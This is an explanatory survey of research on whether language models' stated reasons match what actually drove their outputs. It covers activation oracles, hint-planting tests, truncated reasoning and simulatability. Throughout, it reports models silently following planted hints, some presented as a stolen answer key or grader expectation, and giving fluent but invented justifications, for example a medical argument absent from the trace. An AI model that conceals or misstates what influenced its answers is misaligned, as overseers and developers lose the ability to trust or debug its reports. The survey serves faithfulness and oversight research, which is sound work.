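Neuronpedia (2026), the website that also hosts the attribution graphs, lets anyone try natural language autoencoders on several open-weight models. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, after a first round of training on summaries. Running one is also slow because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 4,100-token refund prompt would take about two million tokens, so a developer would have to choose a few positions, such as the last token before the refusal.

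### How a fluent description can be wrong

Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) discusses a less obvious problem called text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the prompt's text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader could. For example, an oracle asked why the assistant refused might recover the words "Do not discuss payments" and give them as the reason because they look like the obvious cause.

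Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the oracle the same question several times. When the oracle had to name a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Among cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but these made up fewer than a fifth of all cases. Repeating the question filters out unstable guesses, but it would not catch an oracle that always names the obvious rule as the cause.

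An oracle's "No" can also be misleading. In one test that Bauer and colleagues describe, the oracle output "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, although its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases fairly well. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them.

Natural language autoencoders also produce descriptions with made-up details. For a text about Korean history, one description included a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens. A developer can check claims about the prompt by reading it, but has no text to check claims about the model's reasoning against.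 Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends looking for themes and confirming them with other methods.

A good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is correct. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a related weakness in a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Still, the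 score seems to depend mostly on the gist of a description, so it gives little support to any single claim.

Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories, where the correct description was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, in which false words helped the reconstruction. For example, the verbalizer might always write "mirror" for a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to interpret "mirror" as a lamp. A separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use these words, which exposed the code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their Claude autoencoders, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the scores. But a faithful paraphrase would still mention a mirror, so their test could miss this kind of code.

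A more direct check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended one couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words to mouse words, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. This kind of test supports only the part of the description that the researchers edited.

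Newer training methods try to reduce false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the text to predict a range of possible activations instead of a single one. They report that this limits the growth of invented claims during training while keeping the descriptions as useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This raised accuracy substantially, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague.

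Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test similar to debugging a prompt. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions where a square marked the right option, then one where it marked a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and reran the model to see whether the square had caused the error. A judge then had to work this out from the autoencoder's description alone. The judge's results improved early in the autoencoder's training and then leveled off, and the better training methods didn't help.

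They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and other researchers on predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than predicting from the transcript alone.

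## Testing stated reasons by planting a cue or cutting the reasoning short

A developer who asks the shop's assistant why it refused the refund gets a new completion, sampled in the same way as the refusal. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that such a text is never a real explanation, because the model cannot consult the activations, parameters or training data behind the answer as it writes. He thinks this is true even if the developer requests the answer and the explanation in a single prompt. He calls these texts "exoplanations" and wants chat interfaces to warn users about them.

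The argument shows that an explanation isn't guaranteed to match the cause, but it doesn't show that the two never match. The model can still use activations from the start of the refusal through attention, so it has some access to what produced the refusal. In a reasoning model, the answer may also depend partly on the reasoning trace. Researchers therefore need to test whether stated reasons match real ones, using cases where they already know the real reason.

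### Planting a cue

The usual way to get such cases is to plant the reason. A researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, then repeats the question with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint is the likely cause. The researcher then checks whether the model's explanation acknowledges the hint:

acknowledgment rate = switched answers with an acknowledgment / all switched answers

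Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. They added biases to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed these biases without mentioning them. Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the design to reasoning models in 2025, using six types of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

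A model may switch to the hinted answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. On a question with four options, a model that drops its first answer and picks another at random will pick the hinted option a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by leaving out the list of options so that a chance match is less likely. A developer can also measure how often the model picks the hinted option when the prompt contains no hint, and subtract that rate.

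### How often models acknowledge a hint

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using hints based on those of Chen and colleagues. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, not counting a hint that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each reasoning trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. A more lenient procedure accepted any trace with a telltale phrase, such as "the professor suggested", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

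| Hint | Claim in the prompt | Switched answers | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, lenient procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | The model chose this option in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Expert | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags near the question give this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
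| Grader | The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Stolen key | Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Under the strict judge, rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation: QwQ-32B scored 56.3% and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which is the same size, scored 81.0%. Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, perhaps because training encourages them to flag misconduct, and least often acknowledged hints presented as the model's own earlier answer.

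DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judges applied different criteria. Given these differences, neither number is a good estimate of how often DeepSeek-R1 would acknowledge an ordinary instruction such as the shop's payments rule.

### Mentioning a hint and giving it as the reason

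The last two columns of the table describe the same traces. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compares the two procedures with a third that only searches for phrases. Overall, the phrase search found acknowledgments in 74.4% of the cases, the lenient procedure in 82.6% and the strict judge in 69.7%. The models' ranking also depended on the procedure. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the lenient procedure (98.9%) but seventh under the strict judge (68.3%).

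The professor hint accounted for about a third of the disagreements between the lenient procedure and the strict judge, more than any other hint. In 883 cases with this hint, the lenient procedure found an acknowledgment and the strict judge did not, while the reverse happened only twice. A trace can mention the professor's opinion, work through the question and arrive at the professor's option as if independently. The lenient procedure counts that mention as an acknowledgment, but the strict judge requires the trace to present the opinion as a reason for the answer.

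Both standards are valid, but they suit different uses. Suppose the assistant writes "The instructions mention payments" in its trace, then says it is declining because the shop cannot refund opened items. By the strict standard, the stated reason is false, but a developer who searched the trace for mentions of instructions would still find the payments rule and could test it. Young compared the automatic procedures with one another, not with human labels, so their error rates are unknown.

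### What the final answer leaves out

A developer who uses a large provider usually sees the answer and at most a summary of the reasoning. Young's keyword count suggests how much this matters. Averaged over the 12 models, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces contained a word connected with the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), also by Young, breaks down 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted answer:

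| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The answers contain no sign of the hint in 67% of these cases, compared with about 12% for the traces. An answer's failure to mention a suspected cause is therefore very weak evidence that the cause had no influence.

The hint appeared in the trace but not the answer in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned a hint, although 93.0% of its traces did.

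Part of the gap comes from the format. The prompts told the models to select exactly one option, and many answers consisted of a single letter. For one question with the stolen-key hint, GPT-OSS-120B quoted the hint in its trace and then answered "B". Giving no reason is less misleading than giving a false one. The keywords are also more likely to match in the traces, because they include common words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up by accident in a text of several thousand tokens. So the 55.4% is not a rate of false explanations.

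False explanations do occur, though. In one question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, the hint pointed to option D. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. Its answer was D, on the grounds that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, so fewer minerals build up on the catheter. That argument appeared nowhere in the trace. Someone who read only the answer would see a fluent medical argument and have no reason to suspect that the hint had influenced it. Young read more than sixty cases closely and found that the most common pattern was a bare letter with no explanation, but doesn't give a rate for invented arguments like this one.

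### Crediting what mattered and nothing else

A planted-cue test scores only the answers that the hint changed, so a model whose explanations always cited the hint would get a perfect score. Those explanations would be useless for debugging, because they would also cite the payments rule for refusals it did not cause.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, closed the loophole by scoring both kinds of error. They gave models trivia questions along with a user's suggested answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They instructed the models to end each reply with a line beginning "RELIED ON:", followed by any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none".

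To find out what the answer did depend on, they removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was present and at most once in the four runs without it. It counted as non-influential if the model rejected it, or gave the same answer in at least three of the four runs without it. They left out the cases in between. The score is the average of two success rates:

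balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

A model that always credits the suggestion, never credits it or decides at random scores 0.50. The eleven commercial models they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Credited when it mattered | Credited when it didn't | Balanced accuracy |
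|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models mostly left the suggestion out of their stated reasons, even when it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini made the opposite mistake, crediting the suggestion almost regardless of whether it had changed the answer. A lack of general ability doesn't seem to explain these mistakes, because Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.69 on the same questions.

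The results also depended on where the information was. When an answer key in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) influenced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model credited it 92% of the time, but it credited influential user suggestions only 8% of the time. GPT-5 never credited the answer key, but the key influenced it in only eight cases. How often a model credits one kind of information is therefore a poor guide to how often it credits another.

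Because Zhou and colleagues remove one piece of information at a time, their test, like a leave-one-out score, would count both of the shop's redundant rules as non-influential. An assistant that wrote "RELIED ON: the payments rule" would get no credit for it, although the developer would have learned something useful.

### Training models to report what they relied on

Zhou and colleagues then used the removal test to produce training data, in a method they call CREDIT. The model answers a question and writes its "RELIED ON" line. The researchers measure whether the information influenced the answer, rewrite only the "RELIED ON" line to match, and fine-tune the model on the corrected replies. The method requires no hand labeling. The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI system.

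The four trained open-weight models scored 0.85 to 0.90 on a test set of 105 questions with user suggestions. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with seven and eight billion parameters, rose from 0.60 to 0.87 and from 0.62 to 0.85. Qwen3-14B rose from 0.80 to 0.90, a gain of borderline statistical significance on such a small set. The commercial models were tested on the larger set, where the three trained models in the main comparison scored 0.79 to 0.81. The trained models therefore clearly beat the commercial models' best score of 0.66, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

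Simpler remedies failed. Prompting Qwen3-8B to name information only if its answer would change without it gave a score of 0.51. Training the same model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning trace brought the trace's score to 0.74 but left the final answer's at 0.50. Training on randomly shuffled labels also gave 0.50, so the improvement came from the measured influence rather than practice at writing the line.

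Zhou and colleagues also report a comparison that is less favorable to the trained models. A rule that attributes an answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree needs no training and scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely arrive at a wrong suggested answer without being influenced. The rule is no better than chance on answers that agree with the suggestion, since it attributes all of them to it. On those answers, the three main trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.82. They had learned something about their own behavior that a reader can't see by comparing the answer with the suggestion, but they were still wrong fairly often.

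Across six types of information, the trained Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 scored responses, or about one in six. Of these, 197 were omissions and 142 were false attributions. The researchers examined 50 of each. In 48 of the false attributions, the model credited information that matched the answer it would have given anyway. In 32 of the omissions, it presented an answer taken from the information as its own knowledge.

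The most important failure for a developer debugging instructions is that training barely improved the reporting of notes placed in the system prompt, where the shop's two rules are. The score for Qwen3-8B rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. The training set contained no such notes, so including them might help, but Zhou and colleagues have not tried it, nor have they trained any model with more than 14 billion parameters. A customer of a closed model can't retrain it this way, but can run the underlying test by removing a rule and counting refusals.

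### What a planted cue leaves open

Planting a cue tests whether a model's stated reasons mention one known cause. If they mention the professor's opinion nine times out of ten, the developer still doesn't know whether the reasons given for one particular refusal included everything that shaped it. The tests estimate how often a model's stated reasons disclose what influenced its output in a particular setting, and the results depend heavily on the setting.

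Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, measured this for 15 open-weight models. They asked about contested matters, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and put the same evidence of the user's political or ethical leanings either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When the evidence came from a tool, every model was less likely to state in its trace that it was tailoring its answer. The drop in rates ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All the models also disclosed the tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Telling them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools for only seven models, in some cases because they disclosed less when the evidence was in the user's message.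 The shop's order record and returns policy reach the model through tools, so their influence may be especially likely to go unmentioned.

Stronger models also follow hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, user suggestions influenced Qwen3-8B 897 times but Claude Opus 5.5 only 126 times. Most of the commercial models' cases came from questions about common misconceptions, which may not resemble the situations in which a business application fails. The test can still be used, however, because all eleven models tested in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026), including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, followed simple hints more often than chance would explain.

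Dhoot and colleagues also replaced the simple hint with one that the model had to decode, for example by doing modular arithmetic. Most models followed these hints without mentioning them about as often as chance would predict. GPT-5.5 silently followed simple hints 38 percentage points more often than chance would predict, but the ones it had to decode only 5 points more often. Models may be unable to easily hide a calculation they need to write out, or they may be less willing to follow a hint once they have to reason about it openly. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, "Do not discuss payments" takes no calculation to follow, so it resembles the simple hints that models can act on silently.

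Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false, because any explanation in words must leave out most of what a model computed. They sampled many explanations for the same question from three small models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, gemma-3-4b-it mentioned it in at least one of 16 explanations almost 90% of the time. When the hint was in metadata or in black squares that marked an option, sampling more explanations hardly increased the chance of a mention.

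The distinction is fair, but a model could reach about 90% while rarely mentioning the hint. If it mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations, it would still do so at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time. A developer who read only one explanation would usually get one that omits the cause. It therefore helps to request several explanations and test every cause that any of them mentions.

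How much an omission matters also depends on what the trace is used for. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, considers a complete record of a model's reasoning a very high bar and treats the trace as a scratchpad for difficult tasks. On that view, a trace can help people notice dangerous plans even if it leaves out small influences. This is less useful to a developer debugging a prompt, because a single short instruction is the kind of influence that a trace may leave out.

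### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can also test whether the reasoning trace contributed to the answer. They stop the model partway through its reasoning, make it answer, and compare that answer with the one it gives after full reasoning. If the answers match even when the model is stopped before it has reasoned, the trace may only justify a choice the model had already made.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, generated a full reasoning trace and cut it after each sentence in turn. At each cut, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, then recorded which answer the model chose. This gives a sequence of forced answers, starting with one from before the first sentence. The answer often changed for a sentence or two and then changed back, so they also calculated results that ignore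 such brief changes.

Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries on average, and it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The main goal of the research is to save that computation. A small classifier that reads the model's activations could stop the reasoning about 500 tokens early, which would lower accuracy by roughly two percentage points.

The average combines tasks with very different results. Apart from brief flips, the answer never changed in 98.8% of tool choices, 67.0% of multiple-choice questions and 63.0% of search queries, but only 23.5% of mathematics problems with numerical answers. Datta and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models.

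Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared forced answers with the judgment of a second model, which read the trace so far and reported whether the trace had reached an answer. On general-knowledge questions, forced answers matched the final answer from early in the trace, long before the second model could tell what it would be. On graduate-level science questions, both measures started near chance and improved together, so the written reasoning seemed to help produce the answer. The contrast was much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS-120B, where a noticeable gap between the two measures remained even on the science questions.

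Forecasting is an intermediate case. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that the forecast a model gave immediately matched the one it gave after reasoning on 67% of questions. Reasoning mostly made the model more confident in its leading candidate, and improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on questions like those in its training.

The remaining text can still be true. Suppose the payments rule makes the assistant refuse even when it has no chance to reason, and the trace then contains "The instructions forbid discussing payments, so I should decline." That sentence is correct even though the model wrote it after the outcome was settled. A forced answer that matches the original also doesn't prove that the answer was already settled when the trace was cut. An assistant that can only grant or refuse a refund will often give the same reply twice by chance, and cutting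 off a trace puts the model in a situation that may have been rare in its training.

Conversely, a trace can affect the answer and still omit its cause. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that didn't mention the planted hint and replaced each one with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their settings, and 60% of the time in one. In those cases the answer depended on the trace, but a developer reading the trace would not have found the hint.

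With an open-weight model, the shop's developer can use forced answers to decide where to look. If the assistant refuses in 18 of 20 runs with full reasoning and in 18 of 20 when forced to reply at once, the refusal probably doesn't depend on the written reasoning, and the developer can edit the rules next. If it refuses in only 4 of 20 forced replies, the reasoning contributes. The developer can then cut the trace after each sentence, force a reply, find where refusals become common and read what the model wrote there. Customers of a closed model can't cut a hidden trace, but if the provider lets them turn reasoning off, they can compare refusal rates with and without it. That comparison won't show them which sentence changed the rate.

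## Testing self-explanations by prediction and intervention

A researcher who plants a cue knows the cause in advance, but the shop's developer usually doesn't. The developer also wants to know how the assistant will treat the next customer. Suppose the assistant explains that it refused the kettle refund because the customer asked for money. If that explanation is right, the assistant should also refuse a customer who wants money back for a toaster, but help one who would accept a replacement kettle. The developer can test this by sending both messages.

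### How much an explanation improves predictions

Researchers call this property simulatability, meaning how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's output on related inputs. Some outputs are easy to predict without any explanation, so a fair test needs two predictions for each related input, one without the explanation and one with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

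normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, so they close a third of the gap to perfect prediction. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, each with two possible answers. The questions asked, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. In six of the seven datasets, the second question described another record from the same data that differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids the impossible cases that automatic editing can produce, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after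 40. Five language models served as observers. They saw both questions and the model's answer to the first, and predicted the model's answer to the second with and without its explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
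| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 gains were positive, and these models include the ones with the lowest and highest gains. The smallest models gave the least helpful explanations, but there was no clear trend above a modest size. The subject of the questions mattered more than model size. Averaged over the models, explanations closed 42.8% of the gap on diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the self-driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on those dilemmas, which means the observers would have done better without its explanations.

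Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many changed answers. When the model's answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it. More accurate observers gained less. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, and Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 76.9%. A developer who already knows how the assistant tends to behave may therefore gain less than the averages suggest.

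For the Qwen 3 models, whose reasoning traces are public, the explanation in the reply helped the observers more than the trace did. This is encouraging for customers of closed models. The traces were over five times as long as the explanations, and only the explanations were written in response to a request to name the important factors.

### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict the wrong answer after reading it. Depending on the model, this happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, and the smallest models had the highest rates. The name is a little too strong, because the observers might have been wrong even without the explanation.

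In one dilemma, a self-driving car could either continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the sexes and changed nothing else. This time GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men, which contradicts the principle it had stated.

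Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal on the same pair, which makes chance less likely. For two open-weight models, the researchers also sampled many answers to estimate how well a perfect observer could do. Randomness in the answers would limit that observer to closing 77.8% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual figure was about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

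Another case is closer to debugging because the explanation left something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 in 1994. It called her occupation the dominant factor and discussed her education and the gender pay gap. When the description changed to a Black, divorced woman in the same job, the model predicted that she earned less. The explanation hadn't mentioned race or marital status. Both features changed at once, so comparing the two predictions doesn't show which of them mattered.

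Explanations from the commercial models helped observers more when the model reported high confidence in its answer. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points when it reported high confidence and by 8.9 points when it reported medium confidence. The open-weight models did not show this pattern consistently.

### How much comes from self-knowledge

An explanation can improve predictions without containing anything that only the model could know. Any sensible account of why an employee might leave would help an observer guess how a model judges a similar employee. To measure this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each family:

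| Model family | Gap closed by own explanations | Gap closed by other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

A model's own explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family. The differences are statistically significant but small, with the other models' explanations providing between 88% and 95% of the benefit. The advantage of 4.3 points comes to about 1.2 more correct predictions per hundred, and the advantage of 1.7 points to about 0.5 more.

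The advantage can still matter in a single case. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would leave her job soon. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there for less than three years, and Sonnet 4.5's focused on her low salary in an entry-level job. When a second question gave her more years at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five observers correctly predicted both models' second answers when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

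The researchers interpret the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, which is information about a model's decision that an outsider lacks. Some of it could come from the reasoning trace, which the model can see when it explains itself, but the Gemma 3 models don't write traces and still had an advantage, although it was the smallest. The advantage also might not require access to the computation behind a particular answer. If a model has learned that short tenure makes people leave, that belief can shape both its prediction and its explanation. The comparison may also be too easy for the model's own explanations, because each substitute came from another model explaining its own decision, not trying to work out how the first model decides. For the refund refusal, a developer could give the prompt and the reply to a different model and ask it for the likely reason, and the answer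 might be nearly as useful as the original model's own explanation.

### Attributions and self-explanations on one scale

Researchers can use simulatability to compare kinds of explanation that have little else in common, because it only requires an observer to make predictions. Hong and Roth (2026) did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* with three small open-weight models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Each of the 1,204 test cases had two questions about the same passage. An observer, GPT-5 mini, saw the model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second.

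The researchers used an attribution method to find the sentence and the word that had influenced the first answer most, and put each into a fixed phrase such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also collected two kinds of self-explanation, one that the model wrote after its answer and one in which it reasoned step by step before answering. The table gives the improvement in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points and without normalization:

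| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Self-explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The single word was useless, which fits the earlier evidence that scores are less reliable for words than for sentences. The weak result for explanations given after the answer matters more to a developer, because the assistant gives this kind of explanation when someone asks why it refused.

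But these gains measure knowledge of the passage as well as of the model. The observer's instructions, which Hong and Roth print in full, include the questions and the first answer but not the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage therefore gives the observer facts it needs for the second question. In one case, the second question asked when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. Without an explanation, the observer predicted a date. From the model's reasoning, the observer learned that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. That was enough to predict correctly that the model would decline to answer, without learning anything about how the model works.

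Several checks help separate the two kinds of information. For Llama, the most influential sentence improved predictions by 16.9 points and a randomly chosen one by 4.5, so the attribution method selected something useful. When another model rewrote the selected evidence as a fluent explanation, the gain fell to about two points. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the observer, the most influential sentence improved predictions for Llama by only 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning still improved them by 17.9. The gain from reasoning is therefore more robust than the gain from sentence attribution.

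In the most informative check, the observer saw one model's reasoning and predicted another model's answers. Llama's own reasoning improved predictions of its answers by 24.0 points, compared with 22.8 for Qwen's reasoning and 19.0 for Mistral's. Across all three models, reasoning from a different model provided 79% to 98% of the benefit of the model's own. Most of the benefit came from information about the task, as in the comparison by Mayne and colleagues.

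The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning traces, which did worse than explanations in one and much better in the other. The length of the traces may account for this. They averaged about 33 words in the Wikipedia test and 722 words in the Qwen 3 test, where observers had to find the relevant part. The Qwen 3 observers also already had all the facts of the case.

### Testing the factors that a model names

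A prediction test scores an explanation as a whole, but a developer who is about to edit a prompt needs to know whether each factor in it is real. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, had models make a decision and name the three factors that influenced it most, in order. They then changed the input and gave every factor two scores:

necessity = runs in which changing the factor changed the output / all valid runs

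sufficiency = runs in which keeping only that factor preserved the output / all valid runs

"Only" here means that the researchers removed the other factors they were studying and kept the rest of the input.

The necessity and sufficiency scores distinguish the two versions of the shop's refund problem. When either rule alone can produce the refusal, removing the payments rule still leaves an 88% chance of refusal, so the payments rule has a necessity of 0.12. Keeping the payments rule and removing the hand-off rule leaves an 87% chance, so its sufficiency is 0.87. When the refusal needs both rules, the payments rule's necessity is 0.88 and its sufficiency is 0.13. If necessity is low and sufficiency is high, the developer should look for a second cause before editing anything.

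In one task, models chose a financial advisor for each of 100 invented clients, whose profiles had 18 fields such as age and financial goals. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 invented prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt or a request for illegal advice. The models had to pick factors from a fixed list. In the advisor task, 24% of the factors they picked changed when the researchers repeated the question. When the models named factors in their own words instead, 93% changed, partly because a paraphrase counted as a change.

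The paper counts eight models, but four of them are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. The averages over all eight are:

| | Choosing an advisor | Rating risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| A factor left out had higher necessity than one named | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| A factor left out had higher sufficiency than one named | 58.1% | 8.9% |

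The correlations compare the order in which a model named its three factors with the order of their measured scores. They range from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a reversed order. If there are no ties, swapping two neighboring factors gives 0.5. The average correlations were usually lower than that, but still above zero, the average for random orders.

The last two rows compare the strongest factor a model left out with the weakest one it named. In the advisor task, the model left out 15 factors, and each score came from only three runs. The highest of 15 rough measurements will often be high partly by luck, so the true rates are probably below 58%. The risk task has lower rates at least partly because each prompt contained at most four risky passages, so the models had few to omit. For the advisor task, averages over sets of factors are a fairer comparison. The three named factors had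 a mean necessity of 0.584, and the three strongest omitted ones had 0.561. The models named influential factors but left out others that mattered about as much.

The models also tended to name the most striking factors. In the risk task, they cited jailbreak attempts more often than any other factor, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the rating more.

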